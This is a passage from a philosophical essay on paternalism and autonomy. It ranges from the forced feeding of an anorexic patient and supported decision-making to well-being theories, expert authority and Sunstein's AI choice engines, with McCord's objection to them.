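That argument is incomplete, because Patricia also has a strong and lasting wish not to be force-fed, which she describes as torture. Someone can want to live and still think a treatment is too terrible to accept. Her own aims therefore justify overriding her refusal only if it comes from her illness. Arbuthnot thought it did, but she also found that Patricia had never had values separate from her anorexia, which makes it very difficult to say what Patricia would want without it.

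Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does a Court of Protection order do more harm than good* finds that clinicians also have "deep and insufficiently understood splits" over how to respond to anorexia. Judges do not always favour treatment. In *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF*, another 2025 case, summarised by Mental Health Law Online, the court agreed that a patient lacked capacity but held that force-feeding her would be futile and highly burdensome.

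Patricia entered a specialist unit in September 2025, where doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act 1983. On 1 July 2026 they began feeding her entirely by tube, using restraint and sedation, although she was still willing to eat and drink. She says she does not oppose treatment in principle but objects to a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. When she asked the Court of Protection to intervene, Peel (2026) ruled in *Re Patricia MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005* that the court had no power to do so. She can still challenge the treatment through judicial review or a human rights claim.

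Peel's ruling points to a large exception to the rule about unwise decisions. Under the Mental Health Act, doctors can generally treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity. Some treatments, such as brain surgery, have extra safeguards. The man in Broadmoor could refuse an amputation because gangrene is not a mental disorder, but he did not have the same right to refuse treatment for his schizophrenia.

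### Supporting a decision instead of replacing it

Defenders of the UN committee's position argue that most people who seem unable to decide have had too little help. In supported decision-making, a disabled person may choose people she trusts to explain the options, help her think them through and communicate her decision. The decision remains hers. A bank might also have to provide its documents in language she understands. The committee says support should build people's confidence and skills, so that they can manage with less help later if they wish.

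This answer is persuasive when someone cannot follow a contract until her brother explains it, or can communicate only by pointing at pictures. The English Act already requires such help, so the disagreement is about what should happen when the help fails.

Support may not resolve a conflict between a person's own wishes. In January 2025, Patricia helped to write a treatment plan that took account of her autism and gave her specially allocated carers, but it lasted only eight days. One failed plan does not show that nothing better was possible, and Patricia has since proposed a completely different approach. But a supporter trying to follow her will must still choose between her wish to live and her refusal of what doctors think will keep her alive. The committee's protection against undue influence doesn't help here because it concerns pressure from other people, not from an illness.

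Advance planning is a more promising reply. A person can write down what she wants others to do in a later crisis, as Odysseus instructed his crew. The committee would let her decide when the instructions take effect, without waiting for a doctor to find that she lacks capacity. In 2023 Patricia told the court that she would accept tube feeding if she were unconscious and it could save her life. Advance planning works best for illnesses that come and go, because the person can plan while she is well. It is less useful for someone who became ill at ten and has hardly been well since.

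The committee takes the strict position that governments should abolish laws permitting forced psychiatric treatment, which would rule out Patricia's current treatment. This position is hard to defend if forced feeding is the only way to save someone who wants to live, but it is also hard to dismiss if forced feeding repeatedly causes terrible distress and no lasting recovery. The case for supporting people before overriding their decisions is much stronger than the case for never overriding them.

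### Australia's right to take personal risks

Australia has written a version of the dignity of risk into its aged care law. The Aged Care Act 2024, in force since 1 November 2025, contains a Statement of Rights, which the Australian Government's *A new rights-based Aged Care Act* (2025) reproduces in full. People who use government-funded aged care have a right to make decisions about their services, money and possessions, to have support in making them, and to have those decisions respected. They also have a right to "take personal risks", including in pursuit of their quality of life, social life, and intimate and sexual relationships.

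These rights cover more than the risks Perske defended, because the Statement does not limit them to prudent or normal risks. They also apply to people with dementia, and the Statement itself sets no capacity test. But the same people also have a right to safe, good-quality care, and the Statement does not rank these rights.

Suppose an 88-year-old man has fallen twice and still wants to walk to the shops alone. If the staff let him go and he breaks his hip, his family may accuse them of neglect. If they lock the door, he can complain to the Complaints Commissioner that they have denied him his right to take risks. Staff who expect more trouble from a broken hip than from a locked door will probably lock it despite that right. How much the new right protects him will depend on how the Commissioner treats complaints like his, and on whether staff who respect his choice are supported when he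 falls.

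## Is there a fact about which decision is best for a person?

Staff who lock the door on an 88-year-old man think that walking to the shops alone is a bad decision for him, while he thinks it is a good one. They may agree exactly about how likely he is to fall. If so, either one side is wrong about what is good for him, or there is no fact about whether the decision is good for him.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

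Whether the man breaks his hip or gets home safely doesn't prove whether he decided well. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave a well-known example of the difference between a good decision and a good outcome in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor has three drugs for a patient. The first will relieve his illness without curing it. One of the other two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

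Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, the partial cure 70 and death 0. Each risky drug is as likely to kill as to cure, so its expected value is 50. The safe drug's is 70, so the doctor should prescribe it.

The doctor should prescribe the safe drug even though she knows it is not the best one for her patient. One of the other two would cure him, and if she guessed right he would be healthier, but she would still have made a bad decision. "The best decision" can mean the one that will turn out best, or the one that makes most sense given what the chooser can know at the time. Only the second meaning helps someone who is still deciding, and it is the fairer standard for judging the decision afterwards.

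People can still be at fault for knowing too little. If the doctor could use a test to find out which drug was the cure, her patient's expected outcome would rise from 70 to 100. The test would therefore be worth up to 30 to the patient, and the doctor would be foolish to skip a cheap one. Running a food stall for a summer would be a similar test for the 60-year-old woman who wants to open a restaurant.

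### What expected-utility theory leaves open

In expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical theory of choice under risk, figures such as the 70 for a partial cure come from the patient's own preferences. We set death at 0 and a complete cure at 100, then ask the patient what chance of a complete cure, with death as the alternative, he would find exactly as attractive as the partial cure. If he says 70 percent, the partial cure is worth 70. In Jackson's original story, the patient has only a skin complaint, so he would presumably demand much better odds before risking death, and the safe drug would score above 99.

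The theory requires people's preferences to be consistent. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. He would pay a penny each time to swap his drink for one he prefers, and after three swaps he would have his original drink and be three pence poorer. We can tell that he has made some kind of mistake without knowing anything about the drinks.

Consistency is a weak requirement, though. Suppose the woman values a failed restaurant at 0 and a successful one at 100. With an 80 percent chance of failure, her plan has an expected value of 20. If she values a quiet retirement at 70, she should keep her savings. If she has wanted a restaurant for thirty years and values a quiet retirement at only 10, she should sign the lease. Under the theory, signing is a mistake only if it conflicts with her own valuation, as it would if she valued retirement at 70. The theory doesn't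 determine whether 70 or 10 is the right figure.

### Pleasure, desire and objective lists

Someone who thinks there is a fact about which decision is best for a person needs an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. Arneson's *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* separates this question from that of which life is morally best, since what is good for one person can conflict with what is good for others.

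One traditional view is that the best decision for a person is the one that brings her the most pleasure. Whether the woman should open the restaurant is then a question of fact, though a hard one to answer, about how much she would enjoy each life. The usual objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. The woman could lie in a tank for twenty years and believe she was running a famous restaurant. Many people would refuse, probably only partly because they distrust the machine. They also want to actually do the things they experience.

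Another answer is that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. This explains what is wrong with the tank, because a woman who wants a restaurant does not get one there. But people want many things only because they are misinformed, and getting those things can leave them worse off.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theories can explain why it seems a waste for the woman to spend her savings on making her former colleagues jealous. But they also imply that a contented recluse would be better off with friends he doesn't want, and it is strange to call something good for him if he would be completely indifferent to it.

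Hybrid theories try to avoid both problems. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes them as requiring that a good have objective value and that the person have some positive attitude towards it. Envy then doesn't count as a good because it isn't worthwhile, and friends don't count as good for the recluse, who doesn't want them. But if a man becomes so depressed that he stops caring about his children, a hybrid theory seems to imply that their company is no longer good for him. It would be more natural to say that their company is still good for him but he can no longer appreciate it.

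These theories agree about most ordinary choices. They all imply that drinking weedkiller is bad for nearly everyone, because it hurts, people do not want to be poisoned, and it ends everything on the list. A person can therefore be quite sure that some decisions are bad without knowing which theory is true. The theories disagree about cases like the envious restaurateur, which are also the cases where people argue most about interfering.

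### Advice from a fully informed self

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) is the most developed attempt to correct people's desires without replacing them. Railton, an American philosopher, imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would upset his stomach further, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better.

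Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and who never errs in working out how to get what he wants. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place. He would want to want clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie. We don't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself because his needs are different; for example, he has no use for more information.

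In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, not because of the advice. Lonnie-Plus is well placed to appreciate those facts. So there can be a fact about what is good for a person that she doesn't know, and this fact can differ from one person to the next. What is good for the woman would depend on what she is like, including how she would cope with failure and how much a dull retirement would bore her.

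Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, raised two objections to such accounts in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains them in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that someone may not care what her ideal adviser wants for her. Suppose a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser must sympathize with the friends to fully understand what she is doing to them, and so may want her to stop. But if she doesn't sympathize with them herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

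Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a similar case, a labourer whose fully informed self loves mathematics. Railton has a partial answer, because the adviser must consider what to want in the labourer's position, which includes his boredom with equations. But if the adviser thinks the labourer could learn to love mathematics, it is unclear whether to recommend the life the labourer would enjoy now or the one he might come to enjoy.

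Rosati also objects that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Comparing peach ice cream with liquorice is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. It is harder to compare a life of close attention to other people's feelings with a life of stubborn indifference to them, because an adviser would have to be the sort of person who lives each life to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could become both sorts of person would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer either life.

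David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) develops the same difficulty. Some lives depend on not knowing about other ways of living. An adviser who has experienced city life cannot also know what it is like to grow up in an Amish farming community knowing nothing else. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, each may change how he judges the rest, leaving him with several opinions instead of one. Sobel also worries that a being with perfect knowledge might see an ordinary human life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead.

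Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, and that her objections apply only to *full* information. Most of them would not apply to an adviser who knew everything the woman herself could know. This retreat seems sensible, and the general approach still has supporters. For example, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that versions based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics maintain.

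An ideal adviser is most useful when information would change what a person chooses without changing her character. Lonnie, for example, needs to learn only one fact, and learning it wouldn't change his character. The restaurant case is harder because running the restaurant might change what the woman cares about. Her informed self could tell her what each life would be like, but would have to judge those lives by either her present tastes or her later ones.

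### Looking for preferences without mistakes

Defenders of nudges, and Sarah Conly in her case for banning cigarettes, say they aim to help people get what they really want. That assumes people would have a settled set of wants once somebody corrected their errors.

Economists used to treat a person's choices as evidence of stable preferences. But experiments found that choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether an adviser says "80 percent fail" or "one in five succeeds". Many economists now treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

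Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method relies on a false picture of the mind, in which a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell's faults, but nobody has explained how the agent inside is supposed to form the perfect preferences that economists assume it has.

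Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even if he knows everything about nutrition, makes no errors of logic and pays full attention, cake may still look more inviting to him when he sees it first. He has made no mistake, so correcting mistakes will not reveal whether he really prefers cake or fruit, and there may be no fact about which he prefers.

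Defenders usually reply that they don't need an inner agent, because they are only claiming that an ordinary person would choose a certain way if she were free of particular errors. This is a fair reply when the error is clear. If the woman has read the forecast backwards, we can tell her so and see what she does. But when her choice changes only with the wording, removing the error leaves two choices and no way to decide between them. Giving her both figures at once is another way of presenting the options, and it might also influence her.

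Weakness of will falls between these cases. A woman who resolves to keep her money and then signs the lease one excited afternoon seems to have one preference when calm and another when excited. Economists tend to side with the calm planner, and they have good reason to if the woman says she signed against her better judgement. But another woman might say that fear had held her back for years and that the afternoon finally freed her. Rational choice theory does not imply that people know what they want when calm but not when excited.

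Robert Sugden, one of the three economists, concluded that economics should stop looking for hidden preferences. In his book *The Community of Advantage*, he proposes replacing the utilitarian foundations of economics with contractarian ones (Collins, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*). Roughly, economists would recommend arrangements that each person could agree to for their own advantage, and would give people more opportunities without judging how they used them. Thoma (2020) explains that traditional welfare economics had the merit of humility about other people's interests, which is hard to keep once economists admit that people's choices are inconsistent.

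Sugden's approach works well for markets, but it would be odd for a friend or relative to adopt it. If the woman asked her brother whether she should open the restaurant, she would want more than confirmation that she had the opportunity.

### When neither option is better

Even someone with full information and perfect reasoning may be unable to find the better option, because there may not be one. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

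Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses an example about careers. You could be a corporate lawyer or a philosopher, and after careful thought you judge that neither career would be better than the other. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice, just as adding a penny to one of two equal piles of money makes it the larger pile. So imagine that the law firm offers you another $1,000. The legal career is now slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. In outline:

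1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with an extra $1,000 is not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.
5. Therefore law and philosophy are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Chang uses a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that one career really is better, or that the two are equal, and you just don't know which is true. You have tasted both drinks, and all that matters is which tastes better to you. You may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea, though better than the first tea, is still no better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could fail to know here.

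This is convincing about drinks but less so about careers, because nobody can try both careers before choosing one. Chang thinks people can still be confident enough that neither career is better, just as an appointments committee that has read all of two candidates' work can conclude that neither is more talented. But the committee knows much more about the candidates than the woman can know about her next twenty years, so some of her difficulty surely comes from ignorance.

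Other philosophers agree that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, but conclude that they cannot be compared at all. Chang replies with an imagined series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the last in a single respect. The series ends with a hopeless sculptor whom she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect cannot make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Boot rejects the principle about small changes, and thinks the argument about the extra $1,000 supports incomparability instead. Another view is that "better" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better.

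An adviser does not need to settle this dispute. If any of these views is right about the woman's choice, it is not true that retirement is better for her, and he cannot correctly tell her that the restaurant would be a mistake. The views also undermine the precise figures used in expected-utility theory. If he asked what chance of success would make the restaurant exactly as attractive as retirement, she might have no exact answer, since anything between 15 and 40 percent might leave her torn.

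According to Chang, two options are on a par if they are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. If they are far apart in overall value, one is better. A bowl of lemon sorbet may be on a par with a slice of apple pie, but a thimbleful of sorbet is not. A risky restaurant and a quiet retirement could well be on a par for the woman if her pension covers her rent, but probably not if failure would leave her homeless. In that case, the adviser may be right that she is making a mistake.

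Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) also explains what people can do when their options are on a par. Some reasons come from the facts, such as a good salary. Chang thinks people can also create reasons by committing themselves to something, such as a spouse or a cause. When the facts favour neither law nor philosophy as a career, a student can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and that commitment may give her most reason to choose it. Or she can drift into law because it is the easiest path or pleases her parents. Chang thinks many law students have drifted into law, but she does not think drifting is irrational.

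Chang lets commitments decide only when other reasons do not, which answers the worry that people could justify anything by committing to it. A more serious worry is that, on her account, a person can drop a commitment as soon as she has doubts. A reason she can cancel whenever she likes seems too weak to settle how she should spend the next twenty years.

Even if commitments don't create reasons, Chang's account helps to explain what is wrong with deciding for someone whose options are on a par. A brother who talks the bank into refusing the transfer has made his sister's life neither better nor worse, so when she complains that the choice was hers to make, he can't reply that she is better off.

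### Goods that a person does not endorse

Now suppose there is a better option, and the woman rejects it. Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that forcing it on her would not improve her life. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) quotes Kymlicka's claim that a person's life goes better only if they lead it "from the inside", by their own beliefs about what is valuable. Kymlicka concludes that a policy that overrides people's beliefs about value is self-defeating.

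The view is most plausible for religion. If a government forces an atheist to go to church every Sunday, he spends an hour a week saying words he does not mean. Even if God exists and prayer is the best thing in life, he still has not prayed.

This view is less plausible for other goods. Sládeček describes a reply by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who distinguishes a strong version of the view from a weak one. In the strong version, an activity is worthless to a person who does not value it. Hurka finds this absurd because it implies that writing plain masterpieces was worthless to Kafka, who thought poorly of them. In the weak version, endorsement makes a good activity better. But then an excellent activity that someone does not endorse could still do more for her life than a trivial one she endorses, and a government might improve her life by pushing her towards the excellent one.

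The Kafka example is weaker than it looks, because the value of his novels to readers doesn't show that writing them made his life better *for him*. If he died believing he had wasted his time, Kymlicka could reasonably say that the benefit went to other people. Hurka's argument against the weak version is harder to answer.

Seat belts are a good test of Dworkin's view, because most people think the law is right to require them. Dworkin can largely agree, because he distinguishes volitional paternalism, which makes people do what serves the aims they already have, from critical paternalism, which tries to give them better lives than the ones they believe in. He says only critical paternalism defeats itself. If a driver wants to stay alive but forgets his belt, the threat of a fine helps him do what he already wants.

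The harder case is Gerald Dworkin's driver, who knows the accident figures and still can't be bothered to wear a seat belt. Suppose the law makes him wear one and it saves him from paralysis. Has the law improved his life by his own standards? He values being able to walk, so the law has not forced on him a good he doesn't care about. He only denies that avoiding a small risk is worth the daily nuisance. If endorsing a good means valuing it, he endorses this one, and Kymlicka's principle does not count against the law.

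Kymlicka could say that the driver must also agree with the ranking, so that nothing improves his life unless he thinks it matters more than what he gives up for it. That would protect the driver, as well as the woman from a bank that kept her comfortable against her will, since she likes comfort but values the restaurant more. But then nobody could be wrong about which of two things was better for him, and both Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin believe that people can be.

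Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, similarly argues that the constraint gives unbelievable answers about some important mistakes people make, unless we read it so narrowly that it permits more paternalism than Dworkin would accept.

People also change their minds. Many drivers who once resented seat belts now fasten them out of habit and would feel uneasy without them. Wolfe's *Liberalism and Paternalism* criticizes Ronald Dworkin for concentrating on profound ethical convictions, when people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and the law helps to shape them. Hurka gives the similar example of pupils who are forced to read Shakespeare at school and may come to love him. If later endorsement counts, the government can impose a good now and hope that people will be grateful. But if it does not count, the pupils who came to love Shakespeare gained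 nothing from their lessons, which is hard to believe.

Dworkin would count later endorsement only if it is genuine, since otherwise a government could improve people's lives by brainwashing them. A reasonable test is whether the person could still change her mind if given good reasons. A reader who loves *Hamlet* but can listen to criticism of it would pass, unlike a cult member who cannot listen to criticism of the cult.

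The endorsement view therefore gives a strong reason not to impose goods that depend on people's beliefs, such as religious worship and perhaps friendship and a chosen career. It gives much less reason not to protect people's health and savings, which they can use for whatever they do believe in. A woman who is prevented from spending her savings on a restaurant can still spend them on something else she values.

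### Objective standards and overrides

Wilkinson points out that the major liberal writers have not been sceptics about the good life, although defenders of freedom sometimes say that nobody may overrule a person's choice because nobody can say what is good for her. According to a review of *Justice for Hedgehogs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, for example, Ronald Dworkin held that moral convictions are true or false, and he thought people could be mistaken about what makes their own lives good.

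Not everyone who wants to overrule people claims to know what they should value. Sunstein writes in *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend* that if welfare is our guide, "means paternalism might be required, not forbidden". This kind of paternalism is supposed to serve people's own ends.

The table sorts four writers by whether they rely on an objective standard of a good life and by whether they would let others override a person's choice for her own good.

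| | Override sometimes allowed | Override not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on an objective standard** | Hurka: some activities are better than others, and mild coercion towards them can improve a life | Ronald Dworkin: people can be wrong about what makes their lives good, but imposing a better life against their convictions does not help them |
| **Relies on no objective standard** | Conly: a ban may serve people's own long-term aims better than their choices do | Sugden: economists should widen people's opportunities and leave the choosing to them |

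Hurka and Dworkin could agree that a quiet retirement would be better for the woman and still disagree about whether the bank should refuse her transfer, because they disagree about whether a good life can benefit someone who doesn't believe in it. Conly and Sugden could both decline to tell smokers what to value but would still disagree about a ban. Conly thinks most smokers have long-term aims that smoking defeats, while Sugden doubts that an economist can find consistent preferences beneath people's choices.

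## Does knowing better give anyone the authority to decide?

Even if a quiet retirement would be better for the 60-year-old woman than a restaurant, and her adviser knows it, he needs a further reason before he or his bank may decide for her.

### Estlund on experts and bosses

The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that knowing what should be done does not entitle anyone to rule. He calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to those who hold it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He still accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which.

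Adding the premise that whoever knows best may make everyone else comply could repair the argument. Estlund tests this premise on religion in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). If it were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, no one else would have to agree that it was. Estlund thinks the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. In his view, expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. That range excludes people whose views are crazy or vicious but includes many who are simply wrong.

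The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair point against anyone who thinks numbers alone give a majority the right to rule. But Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury was wrong. A coin toss would not bind the jailer, so it matters that trials are fairly good at identifying the guilty. On this view, knowledge helps to justify a procedure that people with different opinions can accept, but it does not entitle any one of them to rule.

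Estlund is writing about governments, but his question seems even harder for the adviser to answer. A country needs a single tax law, so somebody has to make it for everyone. The woman, however, can open a restaurant while her neighbours keep their money in the bank, and nobody has to decide for all of them.

Most reasonable people would accept the adviser's claim to know how many restaurants fail, but many would reject a claim to know how a woman of 60 should live, even if he happened to be right. A weakness of Estlund's test is that someone who wanted to overrule her could call her view crazy, and Estlund admits that the line between reasonable and unreasonable views needs more work.

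Knowledge can still be part of what justifies interference. Mill's passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge both because the passer-by knows the bridge is unsafe and because the man does not want to fall. Estlund claims only that this knowledge is not enough by itself.

### Raz on when to follow a directive

Raz gave superior knowledge a larger role. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes the two conditions that matter most here:

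- *Normal justification.* The person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she follows the directives than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
- *Independence.* The matter is one on which it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself.

If one person has authority over another, his directive replaces at least some of her own reasons, so she should not weigh it alongside the reasons it replaces. For example, once the law requires people to drive on the left, a driver should not keep reconsidering whether driving on the right would be better.

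Suppose a doctor tells the woman to take one tablet twice a day for a week. She will almost certainly do better by obeying than by working out the dose herself, and it hardly matters whether the choice is hers, so both conditions seem to hold. Whether she should have a risky operation, however, depends on how much she minds pain and what she wants to do with the years she has left, which she probably knows better than the doctor. Many people would also say that this choice should be hers even if the doctor would choose better.

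Estlund points out that even when it makes sense to defer to a doctor, the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. He distinguishes authority, the moral power to put someone under a duty by commanding her, from legitimacy, the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing the command. So the fact that a patient ought to take her tablets does not mean that anyone may force her to.

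The woman's tax adviser also seems to satisfy Raz's conditions when he tells her which expenses she may deduct. She wants to pay what she owes and no more, and she would make more mistakes on her own. Nobody's character depends on choosing their own deductions. Yet the adviser cannot order her to do anything, so she may be foolish to ignore him, but she would not be disobeying him.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall used a similar case against Raz. He imagined that he would save best for retirement by following a financial expert's directives. The expert seems to meet the normal justification condition, but she has no right to his obedience.

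Raz agreed that the expert has no such right, but denied that she meets the condition. Once Darwall believes what she says about a fund, he knows as much about which fund to choose as she does. Taken alone, this reply has the awkward implication that the expert might have authority over a stubborn client because he refused to believe her and so still knew less than she did.

Raz's further explanation is better. He says an instruction does not meet the condition if the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view, and that view does not depend on her giving the instruction. A pension fund is good or bad whatever the expert says about it. A traffic law is different, because the law itself makes the left the correct side to drive on. The adviser's warning about restaurants is like the expert's view of the fund. On this reading, the adviser cannot gain authority over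 the woman just by telling her the truth, and Raz is closer to Estlund than he first appears.

The woman also has to be able to tell that the adviser knows better. Raz requires this too, although Placani criticises the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's directives are of little use if working out what they require is as hard as weighing the reasons oneself. If the woman had to study restaurants for a year before she could recognise a good adviser, she might as well use what she had learned to judge her own plan.

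A person can follow an expert and still think for herself. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that people would probably do better to obey the state out of habit, and break the habit when necessary, than to exclude their own reasons altogether. The same approach seems sensible with a tax adviser. A client can follow his advice routinely, but she should stop if he tells her to deduct a family holiday.

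Following a cautious adviser about the restaurant would probably satisfy Raz's first condition if the woman wants a secure old age above all, but perhaps not if she has spent thirty years wanting a restaurant.

The independence condition is harder to apply, because people who accept it can disagree about which decisions it protects. Most would protect the choice of a spouse or a religion but not the choice of a tax deduction. Opening a restaurant at 60 seems closer to choosing a career than to filling in a tax return. Even so, the woman could follow a solicitor's instructions about the repair clause in the lease and still decide for herself whether to sign it.

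### Taking moral beliefs on trust

Philosophers have studied the value of deciding for oneself most closely in the case of moral beliefs. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

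Hills allows that if the friend is right, Eleanor may *know* that eating meat is wrong. But Hills thinks she still lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. If someone offers her leather shoes, she may have to ask her friend again. Hills also thinks Eleanor's conduct has less moral worth, because she does not act for the reasons that make it right. She gives up meat because of what her friend said, not because of what happens to animals.

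In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), the American philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to know all the relevant facts about meat and still rely on someone else to say whether eating it is wrong, when nobody finds it odd to take a train time on trust. The difference is puzzling if there are moral facts and some people know them better than others. In later work, McGrath points out that a moral expert's record is difficult to check. We can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but we normally have to use our own moral judgement to find out whether someone's moral advice was correct.

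The philosopher David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people should sometimes defer anyway. In his example, he must decide whether to support a war. He has often supported wars and later concluded that he was wrong, while a friend has judged them better from the start. If he relies on his own judgement instead of deferring to his friend, he runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust war. Enoch accepts that he loses something by deferring, such as moral understanding, but thinks it would be wrong to put other people in more danger for the sake of his own moral achievement.

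Enoch's argument is convincing when the mistake would harm other people. Suppose the woman is tempted to borrow £5,000 from the money she is holding for her brother, planning to return it within a month. A friend whose judgement she trusts tells her not to, but she cannot see why it would be wrong. She should leave the money alone. She can still try to understand why, as Hills would want, but she doesn't have to succeed before taking the advice.

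The argument gives her less reason to defer about her own savings, because she is the one who would lose them. It also concerns when a person should choose to trust someone else, so even if she ought to trust her friend about the restaurant, it doesn't follow that her friend may stop her from opening it.

### Hayek on local knowledge

Many defenders of free choice would reject the assumption that someone else knows better. Mill thought that an ordinary person knows far more about her own circumstances than anyone else can. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). *Algorithmic Central Planning* (Pałka, 2020) quotes its opening, where Hayek says that planning an economy would be purely a problem of logic if we had all the relevant information, started from a given system of preferences, and had complete knowledge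 of the available means.

Hayek denied that any planner could have all the relevant knowledge, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among many people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why.

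The woman may have knowledge of this kind, for example that the best cook in town is about to leave his job, or that the empty office block across the street will reopen in the spring. The adviser's 80 percent figure is an average for many restaurants and may leave out both facts. But she could tell him about them, and a computer might be able to take account of far more such details than he can.

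### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) notes that Mill and Hayek emphasised knowledge as the foundation of freedom of choice. He argues that AI "choice engines" could help with the mistakes people make even when they know their own circumstances, by correcting their ignorance and biases while respecting their freedom to choose.

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, defines a choice engine as a tool that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. Someone buying a laptop might say that it must cost less than $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours on a battery. The engine, which may or may not use AI, would then suggest a few laptops.

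His main argument for such engines is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it, although those who lack it need more help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A tax or a ban also treats everyone alike. A personalised engine could help a man who regrets his late-night snacks without interfering with his wife's choices.

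One bias Sunstein hopes to correct is giving too little weight to the future. He cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. But he also cites research suggesting that buyers pay close attention to fuel economy, and he says this bias has to be demonstrated.

Some choice engines would only list suitable options, which would not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine might display the question "are you sure you want to?" and require several clicks before someone could choose a pension plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might allow only the plan it selected. Sunstein wants a high degree of freedom of choice, but he calls the case for it "only a presumption", which large enough harms to people's future selves might outweigh.

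So a defence of engines that leave every option open does not justify everything he might permit. An engine could tell the woman that a food stall suits her better than a restaurant, or make her confirm her decision three times, and she could still open the restaurant. An engine that blocked access to her savings would need a different defence, and its accuracy alone would not be enough.

### McCord's reply

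Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, objects even to engines that leave every option open. In *Brave New Nudge*, he quotes Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". McCord thinks Sunstein then ignores the romantic side. Mill said that people know their own circumstances best, but he also said that choosing develops their judgement.

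McCord imagines a woman who buys the car a good recommendation engine suggests. The car may be better than the one she would have picked, but she has not weighed the alternatives or asked herself what she cares about. Doing this once hardly matters. If she does it with every significant choice for ten years, McCord thinks, she will keep her formal freedom but lose much of her ability to judge for herself.

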